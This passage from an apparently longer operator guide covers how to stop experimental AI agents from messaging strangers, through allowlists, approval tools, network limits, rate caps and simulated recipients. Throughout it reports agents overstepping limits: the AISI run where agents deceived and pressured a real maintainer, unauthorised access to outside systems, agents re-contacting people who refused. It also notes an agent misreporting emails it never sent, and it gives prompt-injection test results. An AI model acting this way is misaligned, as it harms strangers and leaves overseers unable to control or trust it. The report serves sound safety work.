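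On 25 December 2025 the agents' goal was to "do random acts of kindness". Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's public logs to reconstruct what followed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, released a month earlier, decided to thank famous programmers. It emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, at 10:43. It had found Pike's real address in a public code change. It then considered Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson for the next email. Another agent, running on GPT-5.2, thanked The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, in an email whose subject line included "no reply needed".

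The agent carefully checked that its email to Pike had been sent, but its notes don't show that it considered whether Pike would want the email. It verified that it had clicked the send button, that Gmail had confirmed the message, that the number of emails in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, and that the new one was at the top.

Pike was furious and posted the email on Bluesky. Willison objected that the experiment wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it, and he later made the same objection about the café in Stockholm. He thought Tekofsky's article had missed the point by dwelling on the errors in the autumn emails, since agents are bound to make mistakes. In his view, the problem was letting agents send unsolicited email without human review.

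### The instruction

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, replied the next day that the organisers had added an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited emails, and had also told them this in a message. The prompt instruction matters more over a long experiment, because the agents rewrite their own memories and sometimes drop things from them, whereas they receive the organisers' part of the prompt at every step.

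Binksmith, quoted by Willison, said the project tests agents on real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, that require contact with the outside world. He said the organisers hadn't properly considered the question because the agents had not emailed many people until recently. In retrospect, he thought they should have changed the prompt during the poverty goal. He expected the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that people had reacted more negatively than the organisers would have predicted.

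The explanation works well for the event and the shop. It is weaker for Christmas Day, because an agent can be kind to the other agents, or to people who have written to it. The organisers had given every agent a mailbox that could reach anyone, whatever the week's goal, but they could have allowed outgoing mail only for goals that needed it.

Binksmith said the agents at first accepted the instruction and completely changed their approach. *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, an article in the trade publication emailexpert, offers some outside support. emailexpert looked at the agents' activity, confirmed the new prompt and noted that the agents had moved on to "consent-centric" documentation. Both reports date from shortly after the change, when the organisers were watching closely.

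Willison realised that some instruction was unavoidable, because the agents had unrestricted use of a computer and nothing else would stop them from opening a new free webmail account. He had initially thought an instruction was a poor remedy, since the organisers could have disabled the accounts instead.

He is right about agents with open internet access, but that doesn't mean disabling outgoing mail would have been useless. The agents sent all the Christmas emails through accounts the organisers had provided, and an agent that has to register for a new account before it can thank a programmer may well choose a different act of kindness. The organisers could also have limited network access, though that would have ruled out some of the tasks they wanted to study.

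### Request outreach approval

The December instruction covered only email, and a flat ban on unsolicited messages would have ruled out much of the work of organising an event. The organisers later replaced the instruction with outreach approval. Under the current rule, which Binksmith describes in the project's FAQ, an agent must use a tool called "request outreach approval" before it contacts real people or posts on a website meant for humans. The agent submits the recipient and the content, and the organisers approve or deny the request. If they deny it, the agent receives a prompt not to go ahead.

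Unlike an allowlist, approval applies to contact forms and comments as well as email, and it lets the agent propose people nobody thought of beforehand. A reviewer also sees the text, so a letter claiming that Heifer had adopted the benefits tool could be caught before anyone received it.

But in practice the approval tool works as an instruction, because the agent has to decide that a message needs approval and then comply if a human denies it. Binksmith mentions nothing that would stop Gmail from sending an unapproved email. The agents also have their own Linux computers, may install any software, and can publish websites.

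The organisers approve a request if the message should provide "substantial value" to its recipient. They introduced the system because the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. The test is much stricter than asking whether a message is harmless, and the Christmas letters would probably fail it. Applied literally, though, it would also block the clean-up agent's email asking the council which permit it needs, because the official gains nothing from the question, even though answering it is part of the job. And it would allow an unsolicited letter that the organisers thought valuable, although by Binksmith's own account they had misjudged how people would feel about the letters at Christmas. A reviewer would do better to ask whether the recipient has invited messages of this kind and, if not, whether the benefit to them is large enough to justify writing anyway.

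One of the two exemptions lets an agent reply without approval to people who contacted it first. Somebody still has to check whom the agent copies in, as with an allowlist that exempts replies.

An agent also needs no approval to contact AIs outside the Village. These messages can still take up people's time. The agent may mistake a person for a program, and people also read many agents' mailboxes and social accounts, as the complaints of spam after Ash's mass mailing suggest. An operator could limit the exemption to a fixed list of AI accounts whose own operators have agreed.

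### Was the rule obeyed?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how well the agents obeyed the approval rule. The organisers have not reported how many requests they received, how many they denied, or how many messages agents sent without a request. A later copy of the AI Village FAQ repeats the rule unchanged, so the organisers evidently still consider it worth having, but this is weak evidence about whether the agents obeyed it.

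The data to measure it exist. Binksmith's team has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers. Someone could list every message from an agent to a person who had not written first, and look for an earlier approval with the same recipient and the same text. This would separate three failures that call for different remedies:

- The agent never asked, perhaps because it didn't regard the message as outreach.
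- The agent asked, received a denial and sent the message anyway.
- The agent received approval and then changed the text or added a recipient.

The list would have to come from the agents' actions or their Sent folders, because their own summaries can omit messages they sent and include messages they didn't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reported outreach emails for its online shop that it had never sent, and learned of the error only when a follower of the project emailed to point it out.

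The organisers would find it hard to notice every breach. They normally intervene in the agents' work only a few times a week, and Binksmith acknowledges that there is a great deal they don't look into. The project began with four agents working two hours a day, and Kozobarich reports 27 agents working eight hours a day, an increase from 8 agent-hours to 216. If each of the 27 asked for approval once an hour and a reviewer spent a minute on each request, the reviews would take more than three and a half hours a day.

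Even a low rate of disobedience adds up at that scale. Suppose each of the 27 agents would write to a stranger twice a day without the rule, and follows the rule 99.5% of the time. Strangers would then receive about one unapproved message every four days. These figures are invented, but an operator needs to know the real ones before promising that agents won't message strangers without approval.

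### The agent with its own mail server

A mailbox list covers even less if the agent can run its own mail server, as the agent that emailed Schneier said it did. In the email, which Schneier published on 2 September 2026, the agent called itself Tenner and wrote that it had full control of a rented computer. It also wrote that receiving servers had accepted six of the seven messages it had sent.

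All of this is the agent's own account, and Schneier printed the email without confirming how it was sent. The second email in the same post, from an agent at a different address, gives some reason to doubt how well such servers work. That agent wrote that it had to send its message through a provider because its own server could not deliver to most mail services.

Tenner also complained that many websites had refused to let it register or had hidden its posts. If that is true, the sites' bot defences limited its contacts more than anything its operator had set up. Those defences vary from site to site, and site owners didn't build them to protect the subjects of experiments.

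The operator could have restricted the computer's network connections. However, an agent with full control of a machine can usually change a firewall that runs on it, so the restriction has to be enforced outside that machine, for example in the hosting company's settings or on a separate machine that all traffic passes through.

### The AI Security Institute incident

The clearest recorded case of agents acting against strangers over an open internet connection arose from a task that involved no correspondence. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

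AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, the agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise, including attempts to deceive real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and pressured the maintainer who had to approve it. The agent used email, the code-hosting site GitHub and other services. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

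| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't show how often an ordinary operator should expect such actions. Most of them came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI also cautions that the events were few, that the conditions were unusual, and that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

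AISI attributes the incident to several causes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents that had everything they needed for the intended solution acted the same way. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against people, because models trained to behave well had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI also had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise as it ran. The activity began on 25 July. A general security alert revealed it on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

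Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had placed no restriction on the network, and found the outcome entirely unsurprising given that AISI had also disabled the filters. AISI largely agrees about the network. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor the tests during each run, and review how it designs its evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).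 AISI had also said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently, but METR does not appear to have published that review by early December 2026.

### Would an instruction have been enough?

AISI's agents had no instruction to leave people alone, so the incident doesn't show that they would have ignored one. A follow-up study suggests that a rule about "real people" may have been unreliable. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, but to a lesser degree.

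The second finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on instructions, because an agent may correctly state that an action would affect a real person and still take it. An operator who asks an agent whether it understands a rule would therefore learn very little about what it will do during a task.

The first finding suggests that rules should leave less to the model's judgement. "Do not contact real people" requires the model to decide who is real, and the Village's approval rule has the same weakness. A rule such as "Write to nobody except these twelve addresses, and submit no forms" avoids this problem and gives the operator something definite to check in the logs.

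These results may not carry over to the clean-up agent, because the models in AISI's tests were trying to solve a hacking exercise with their filters off. The Village's agents changed their behaviour as soon as Binksmith asked them to, and an ordinary agent with an ordinary goal will probably follow a clear instruction nearly all the time. But when it doesn't, any harm falls on strangers, and the operator can't tell in advance when that will happen, so instructions alone are not enough. AISI (2026) also concludes, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

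### Network limits that were not in place

A network limit can also fail, usually because someone has misconfigured it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

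The prompt probably made matters worse. A model told it is offline has good reason to assume that anything it reaches is part of the exercise. Operators should therefore avoid telling an agent that it is offline or that its contacts are simulated, unless a technical limit makes this true.

These errors can also stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

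Checking the limit before an experiment is far less work. The operator can log in to the agent's computer, try to open several forbidden websites and connect to an outside mail server, and confirm that every attempt fails. Repeating the test after any change to the setup is worthwhile, and so is logging refused connections while the agent runs. A log with no refusals may mean that the agent never tried to make a forbidden connection, or that the limit isn't working.

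### Combining the measures with an allowlist

The operator's mailbox list already prevents the clean-up agent from emailing anyone except the twelve volunteers. The table shows how the other measures affect the remaining routes, assuming the network limit permits only the webmail page and a few websites about parks.

| Route to a stranger | Mailbox allowlist | Instruction or outreach approval | Network limit |
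|---|---|---|---|
| Email from the agent's own account | Blocks it | Prevents it if the agent complies | No effect |
| A new mailbox at another provider | No effect | Prevents it if the agent complies | Blocks it |
| The agent's own mail server | No effect | Prevents it if the agent complies | Blocks it |
| A post on a social network | No effect | Prevents it if the agent complies | Blocks it |
| A contact form on a permitted website | No effect | Prevents it if the agent complies | No effect |

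The contact form is hard to block because the agent has a legitimate reason to visit the page. One solution is to replace the browser with a function that fetches a page and returns its text. The agent can then read about the tree-planting charity but can't fill in the form. The function should accept only plain page addresses, since a few forms can be submitted through the address itself. The agent also no longer needs the webmail page, where it might have opened a second account with the same provider, because it can send email through a function with an outbound check.

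Outreach approval is most useful as a way to make exceptions to these limits. To ask the charity for saplings, the agent submits the charity's address and the text of its email. If a human approves the request, the operator's program either adds that one address to the allowlist or sends that exact text without changing the list. If the human denies it, the block stays in place whether or not the agent complies. For a contact form, the human can paste in the approved text and submit it. This is slower than the Village's system, and it suits an agent that makes a few requests a day better than 27 agents that each make several.

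Some experiments can't accept such limits because they study what an agent does with open internet access. Their operators must rely on instructions and approval for every route they can't block. They can still put an allowlist on the mailbox they provide, which would have stopped the letters sent to Pike, Hejlsberg and van Rossum at Christmas. They can also monitor the agent as it works and have someone ready to stop it, because AISI took three days to discover its incident and then ended it in about an hour.

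## Limits on how many messages an agent sends

Throttling caps how many messages an agent may send in a given period. This limits how many go out before someone monitoring the agent notices a problem and stops it. Throttling doesn't require a list of recipients, so an operator can use it for tasks that a fixed allowlist would rule out.

Rate limits work best against loops, such as when an agent run by Shapira and colleagues kept answering the same messages. Nylas considers a runaway loop the most harmful failure and recommends capping mail volume first.

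### The token bucket

A common method of throttling is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. Each message costs one token, and the operator's program refuses a message when less than one token is left:

```
tokens = B
for each request to send:
    tokens = min(B, tokens + r × hours since the last request)
    if tokens >= 1:
        tokens = tokens - 1
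        send the message
    else:
        refuse it
```

B is the maximum number of messages the agent can send in a burst, and r is the number it can send per hour after that. With B = 5 and r = 2, the agent organising a park clean-up could write to five volunteers at once and then send one message every half hour.

The operator can calculate in advance how many unwanted messages an agent could send before someone stops it. Suppose a human stops the agent d hours after it starts sending messages it shouldn't. The bucket holds at most B tokens at the start and gains at most rd more during the delay. Each message uses one token, so the agent can send at most B + rd messages, rounded down to a whole number. It reaches that maximum if the bucket is full at the start and the agent uses each token as soon as it can. For k agents with a bucket each, the maximum is k times as large.

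The table uses B = 5 and r = 2. Kozobarich counted 27 agents in the AI Village, and AISI took roughly 73 hours to discover and stop its agents' attacks.

| Delay before a human stops the sending | One agent | 27 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 189 |
| 8 hours | 21 | 567 |
| 73 hours | 151 | 4,077 |

If the operator notices quickly, most of the messages come from the initial burst, so reducing B helps most. Over 73 hours, the burst accounts for only 5 of the 151 messages, so the operator has to lower r or notice sooner.

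If each of 27 agents has its own bucket, the buckets can't limit them to fewer than 27 messages in total, because a bucket needs room for at least one token to let any message through. If all the agents share one bucket, they can send at most B + rd messages, however many agents there are. But one looping agent can then use up the tokens the others need, so an operator with many agents may want a small bucket for each as well as a shared one.

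An operator can also set r to zero and refill the bucket by hand after reading what the agent has sent. The agent can then send at most B messages between refills, however long the operator takes to notice a problem. This is the safest setting for an unattended overnight run, although the agent may run out of messages halfway through a legitimate task.

The formula assumes that the program refuses excess messages and doesn't store them. According to Cloudflare's *FAQ* for its email service, messages over its limits may be queued or rejected. If they are queued, an operator who stops the agent must also empty the queue.

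The limit also counts an email as one message, however many people receive it. When Ash warned all its contacts about a fake emergency, it could have addressed one email to all 52 or more of them and used a single token. Requiring one token per recipient fixes this.

### Fifty an hour and two hundred a day

Nylas uses a daily cap rather than a token bucket. In its example, the platform caps a prototype agent at 200 messages a day, and the operator's own code adds a cap of 50 an hour. The hourly cap stops the agent from using up the daily one in minutes. If an operator sets no daily cap, the maximum in their billing plan applies, which Nylas says is usually far more than one agent should need.

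The hourly code counts the messages sent in the past 60 minutes and blocks the next one if the count has reached 50. An agent can therefore send 50 messages at once and 50 more after each hour, reaching 200 in three hours. If the daily count restarts at midnight, an agent that begins in the evening could send 400 in seven hours. These limits are far too high for an experiment with twelve volunteers, though they may be low for a business.

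The sample code has other gaps that matter in an experiment. It keeps the count in the program's memory, so a restart sets it back to zero. It also attaches an "idempotency key" to each request, a label that Nylas uses to avoid sending the same email twice if a request is repeated. But the code generates a new random key each time it runs, so if a looping agent requests the same email twice, Nylas sends both copies. A key computed from the recipient and the text would catch exact repeats for an hour, which is how long Nylas stores a key, but it wouldn't catch repeats that the model had reworded.

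### A quarter of an hour apart

In the AI Village log that Willison reconstructed, the agent sent the three Christmas Day emails to famous programmers about 15 minutes apart. Nylas' cap of 50 would have allowed all three, as would a cap of three. With B = 1 and r = 1, the program would have refused the second and third emails when the agent first tried to send them, but the agent could have tried again an hour later.

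Pike was furious about a single email, and any cap above zero lets an agent send a first message to somebody. A cap limits how many people the agent bothers before a human steps in. An operator who wants to protect every stranger still needs an allowlist or a human who approves new contacts.

Nylas recommends human approval for the first message to each new domain. An experiment should instead require approval for the first message to each new address, for the same reason that an allowlist should contain full addresses.

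### What the cap counts

A cap can count messages by sender, by recipient or across the whole experiment, and each count limits a different harm.

| Cap | Example | Harm it limits | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per agent | 10 messages a day from each agent | A single agent in a loop | Many agents that each send a little |
| Per recipient | One unanswered message a week to each person | Pestering one person | One message each to a great many people |
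| Per new recipient | Two new people a day for each agent | The number of strangers an agent contacts | Repeated messages to people it has already contacted |
| Per experiment | 30 messages a day from all agents together | The total burden on outsiders | All 30 going to the same person |

A cap on messages per recipient works only if it counts messages from every agent in the experiment. It should count only unanswered messages, or it would cut off a conversation the recipient wants to continue.

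The cap on new recipients comes closest to what this kind of experiment needs, but commercial services offer it least often. InboxAPI's *Limits & Fair Use* describes one version, in which each account has five slots for outside recipients as well as hourly and daily quotas. If the user can empty and refill a slot, the slots limit how many outsiders the agent can write to at one time but not the total.

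Even a strict daily cap lets agents contact many people over a long experiment. If 27 agents may each write to two new people a day, they can reach 1,620 strangers in 30 days.

### Whom the mail providers' limits protect

An operator shouldn't rely on mail providers' own sending limits to protect strangers. Nylas' *Restrict AI agent email recipients* notes that ordinary providers' limits are daily totals for a whole account. They don't separately limit how much any one person receives.

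Cloudflare says it limits sending to prevent abuse and spam and to keep deliverability high for all users. Deliverability is the likelihood that mail reaches the inbox rather than the spam folder. It depends on the sender's reputation, which reflects factors such as bounces, complaints and sudden changes in volume. A customer who sends spam can damage delivery for others who share the same servers, so the provider has a strong interest in stopping large volumes of bad mail, but a single unwelcome email to a philosopher does it no noticeable harm.

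The limits are also generous, because the customers are businesses. Under Nylas' *Agent Account usage limits*, an organisation can send 10,000 emails a month and pay to send more. Separate limits apply to sending speed and recipients per message. Cloudflare considers requests for higher limits. In its launch announcement, AgentMail listed Gmail's "restrictive rate and sending limits" among the problems it had set out to solve. Mailbox providers such as Google have extra rules for bulk senders, who send thousands of messages a day, but few experiments come near that volume.

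MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe have an abuse problem* similarly argues that limits on each account protect the provider's billing but do little for anyone downstream, since an abuser can run many small agents in parallel. MailChannels sells email services and so has an interest in the argument, but the arithmetic supports it, because the total number of messages an abuser can send grows in proportion to the number of agents, k.

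Spam complaints give recipients some protection. If enough people report a sender's mail as spam, the sender's reputation falls and less of its mail reaches inboxes. But this happens only after many people have received the mail, and an agent that sends a few polite emails a day may never draw enough reports.

AgentMail's later sign-up service for agents is stricter. According to AgentMail's *Show HN* post, an agent can create a mailbox by itself, but it can email only its human, at most ten times a day, until that human claims it with a one-time code. This keeps an unclaimed agent from emailing strangers unless it makes up an address for its human that belongs to someone else, in which case that person could apparently receive the emails.

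### Forty emails to one professor

In September 2026, the platform iLands showed what can happen when nobody counts messages by recipient. Its users create agents that have a lasting identity and memory and can have their own email addresses. The agents need "tokens" to pay for their computing, which are unrelated to the tokens in a bucket. A thousand tokens cost $1. Kaixin Tang, the founder, wrote that a new agent started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and that agents spent an average of about 230 a day. At that rate, an agent runs out in two to six weeks unless it earns more, so it has a constant reason to look for customers.

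Around 10 September, Tang said there were more than 27,000 agents. Six days later, the site showed over 70,000 active agents, according to Antipov's (2026) report on a Russian security news site, *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту*. The two figures may not be counts of the same thing.

Jeff Sebo, who studies the moral status of AI systems at New York University, is the person known to have received the most email. He told Koebler that he first noticed the messages on 9 September and received about 40 in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. In a few, the agents only asked him questions, but in most they asked for a donation or offered to work for pay.

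Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received more than a dozen messages from AI agents in three days, most offering to do his research for about $25. He describes them in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). In a post on 11 September, Smith (2026) counted four in the previous three hours. Tangermann reports that Futurism received more than a dozen over six weeks, and 404 Media received three while its reporters were writing their article. Codega (2026) reports in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* that an agent called Valdris asked the games site Rascal to announce its five-page adventure, on sale for 2,500 tokens. These recipients all complained in public, so they probably received more than most.

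Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had "found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". Tangermann also reports that when Cameron Berg complained about a manipulative email, Tang replied that neither iLands nor any human had specified its target or framing.

The statement is plausible, because 40 emails a week require no coordination. If 70,000 agents each send one email a week, Sebo receives 40 when one agent in 1,750 picks him. Agents that run on similar models and search the same web for someone interested in AI agents will often find the same few people. Even a cap of one email a week per agent would have let all 40 through.

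But the statement doesn't settle who is responsible. A user may give an agent a goal without choosing its targets, and Codega thinks Valdris's user probably told it to make and market a product. iLands gave its agents mailboxes and a need for money, and apparently had no working check on whether another agent had just written to the same person.

### Four controls, one of them in place

Tang announced that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was "continuing to review cross-agent deduplication, rate limits, and stop-contact controls", none of which was in place. Koebler confirmed that emails now included a link that let recipients opt out of an individual email or of everything from iLands.

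Deduplication between agents would have helped Sebo most. Before an agent writes to someone, the platform would check whether another agent had recently written to that address, and block the message if so. With a limit of one first message per address per month, he would have received one email that week instead of 40, provided they all went to the same address. The platform has to record each message before sending it, because two agents writing at the same moment would otherwise both be allowed through.

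An unsubscribe link, which anti-spam law may require, can only prevent messages after the first. To use it, the recipient has to read enough of the first message to find the link and trust it enough to click.

### Refusals that every agent has to respect

An operator's agents all have to share a stop-contact list, which is a blocklist of people who have asked not to hear from them. On 16 September, somebody at Rascal answered Valdris with the site's policy against AI-generated work, and Valdris noted in its memory that "*Rascal News* said no today." Codega reports nothing to suggest that this note would have stopped the platform's other agents from writing to Rascal.

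Even an agent that remembers a refusal may write again. Antipov reports that some iLands agents promised not to write again without a reply and then repeated their offer. The program that sends the mail should therefore enforce the refusal.

The operator also has to decide how much a refusal covers. *Outbound emails FAQs*, from the customer-support software company Featurebase, distinguishes between people who unsubscribe from all email and people who opt out of one topic but can still receive messages on others. For agents, a refusal should cover all messages from all of the operator's agents unless the recipient says otherwise. A person who tells one agent to stop can't know how many others the operator runs, and shouldn't have to refuse each of them.

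Some people refuse by replying "no thanks", complaining on social media as Sebo did, or closing an account, rather than by clicking a link. Antipov describes how administrators on the social network Mastodon blocked automated sign-ups by iLands agents, and the agents then sent them personal requests to be let in. One bot tried to register 19 times. A human, or at least a program that errs on the side of adding people, has to add such refusals to the list. Erring that way is better because adding someone by mistake loses the experiment one contact, while missing a refusal means writing again to someone who has already said no.

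Some agents also check a recipient's policies before they write. Valdris read the guidelines of another games site, EN World, found that it didn't accept AI-generated work and sent it nothing. This spares the recipient even the first email, but it works only if the recipient has published a policy and the agent chooses to look for it.

A shared opt-out list restricts only the operator who keeps it. If Sebo opted out of all email from iLands, he could still get email from an agent that a student runs at home.

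### After the unsubscribe link

First messages from iLands continued after the link appeared. On 16 September an agent wrote to the newsletter author Dan Hon that it was 18 days old, had made no sales and had "a growing pile of unanswered letters". Hon reprinted the email in *Dan, stop encouraging it* (Things That Caught My Attention, 2026). He hadn't yet had any reason to use the link, so the email doesn't show that the link had failed.

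*I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026), a post of 12 October, revisits the case, but it is weak evidence because an iLands agent wrote it. It confirms that the link existed but doesn't test whether it worked. It also points out that Smith's article gives different totals for different periods, which makes the volume hard to compare with anything later.

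Nobody appears to have published evidence that the link stopped further emails, or that iLands introduced the other three controls. Recipients could test the link by opting out of all iLands email and counting the emails that still arrive from the ilands.app domain over the next month. Only iLands can measure the effects of the other controls. It could publish how many first messages its agents attempted each week, how many different people the agents reached and how many messages each control blocked.

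## Simulated coworkers and emulated inboxes

A cap on messages still lets an agent contact some strangers. An operator can prevent this, without restricting what the agent tries to do, by replacing the recipients with software. The agent chooses recipients and writes to them as usual, but its messages go to a server that delivers nothing or to a second language model that replies in the recipient's place.

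### One email and four substitutes

Suppose the agent organising the park clean-up emails the tree-planting charity it found online and asks for 30 saplings.

A **mail capture server** accepts this email and stores it, but has no code for forwarding it to the charity. It looks like an ordinary outgoing server to the agent's mail program because it accepts the usual SMTP commands and returns a success code for each. The operator can read the text and see every envelope recipient, including blind copies. Software developers use such servers to test newsletters and password resets without emailing their customers.

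For an agent with only a send function, a dry run gives the same protection as capture. Capture is more useful when the agent has a command line, because a firewall outside the agent's machine can redirect all SMTP connections to the capture server. That would also capture mail from a script the agent wrote or a mail server it installed. The operator has to block webmail and contact forms separately, because they use ordinary web connections.

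Nobody answers captured mail. The server also normally accepts mail to addresses that don't exist, so an agent that makes up addresses, as the AI Village's agents did in autumn 2025, would get a success code for each one and never learn of its mistake.

A **scripted reply** is an answer that the operator writes in advance and a program puts in the agent's inbox. For example, the operator might have the charity reply that it has saplings but the council must approve the site first. Every run gets the same text, so any differences between runs come from the agent. But the reply doesn't adapt to the agent's message, so an agent that asks which species are available still receives the text about the council.

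Scripts work best when the agent only has to react to fixed text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a browsing task with no internet connection, in which the agent could reach a simulated message board. OpenAI had filled the board with messages urging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. The newer GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions.

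A **language model playing the recipient** can handle the question about species. The operator tells the model that it coordinates planting for the charity, has only 20 saplings left, and should mention the council's permission only if the agent asks. The model reads the agent's email and writes a reply. But two runs may now differ because the simulated coordinator behaved differently.

With an **emulated tool**, the operator needs neither a mail server nor an inbox. When the agent tries to send the email, a language model generates a fake result from the request, such as a confirmation with a message number. When the agent checks its inbox, the model generates the contents, including the charity's answer. ToolEmu, a test framework from 2023, was an early example of this approach. Emulation saves the work of building each tool, since a written description is enough, but the fake inbox on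 Tuesday may lack a message that was there on Monday. OpenAI's simulator can run code in a reconstructed copy of the agent's workspace, so some of its results are based on real files.

### The main test environments

*AgentDojo* (2024) is mostly an emulated office. It has 70 tools, 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send a Facebook security code to the attacker's address. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the tools read and change a stored state, and a fixed program checks that state after the run to determine, for example, whether the agent sent an email. The test doesn't need a person to answer the email or a language model to judge the result.

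Colleagues matter more in *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which imitates a small software firm. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on it, the firm's project management, code, chat and file-sharing services all run on the tester's own machines, and language models play the employees. The chat service, RocketChat, is part of 79 of the 175 tasks. In one, the agent has to write a job description for a graduate engineer and gets the requirements from a simulated project manager. The agent can also ask colleagues for help, as *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) notes, and it earns partial credit for each checkpoint it reaches.

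In tau-bench, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning an order. It talks to an agent that must follow a shop's or airline's policies and change a database. The agent passes if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent's answers contain the required information. A successor, tau²-bench, also lets the customer take actions.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent run a vending machine business. The agent emails simulated wholesalers to buy stock, and each morning it learns what customers bought and whether it has new mail. It can use a real search engine, so it may find a real wholesaler's name, but the reply to its email still comes from the simulation.

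Scores from when these environments first appeared are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, and newer tests of similar skills are more informative. *SlackBench* (2026) tested 33 models and agent programs on collaborative research projects, with the information spread over Slack conversations, documents and code. The best reached about 80% accuracy, and most scored below 66%. In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent manages 20 vending machines, four of five models did worse than a program that restocked by fixed rules. Resistance to planted instructions has improved much more. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks when Shi and colleagues tested it without a defence, while GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of the attacks in OpenAI's own test. The gap is too large for differences between the two tests to explain all of it.

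### The argument for substitution

The case for using these substitutes instead of strangers is short:

1. An operator should not take up strangers' time if another method would give the same knowledge.
2. A simulated recipient loses no time, and nobody is deceived.
3. An agent's behaviour towards a simulated recipient predicts its behaviour towards a real one.

Therefore an operator who wants to know how an agent treats people should use simulated recipients.

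The first premise follows from what went wrong in earlier field experiments, and the second is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the third, which some evidence supports. Andon Labs' agent lied to suppliers in a vending simulation before the company gave an agent a real café. AISI's simulated version of its July exercise reproduced attacks like those its agents had made on the real internet.

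AISI has since run a similar simulation with GPT-6 Astra, in which language models invented every tool result. According to OpenAI's card, the agent's actions included writing malicious code for a public project and creating fake identities to deceive the project's developers. No experimenter could justify testing this behavior on real developers. The agent acted this way in 60 of 499 runs when the task description didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when the description more explicitly ruled out access.

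The third premise can still fail if the program responds differently from a person, which changes what the agent has to deal with, or if the agent suspects a simulation and treats the program differently than it would a person.

### Simulated customers are too helpful

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 tau-bench tasks. The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

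The simulators were easier to deal with. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulator would typically supply a full name, an email address and an order number at once. Zhou and colleagues also measured how the two sides wrote:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
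| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts rely on matching words and phrases, so they are approximate. The largest differences are too big for that to matter much.

A more capable model doesn't reliably make a better simulator. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index that combines behaviour, success rates and ratings, whereas separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Zhou and colleagues also tried telling one simulator about their findings so that it would act more like a person. Some of its habits improved, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

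Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that averages can hide the problem. They sorted tau-bench's shopping tasks by how often an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated customer, from none of five attempts to all five, and picked three tasks at each of the six levels. The simulated success rate for this set is therefore 50% by construction. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks close. To compare the two level by level, they calculated

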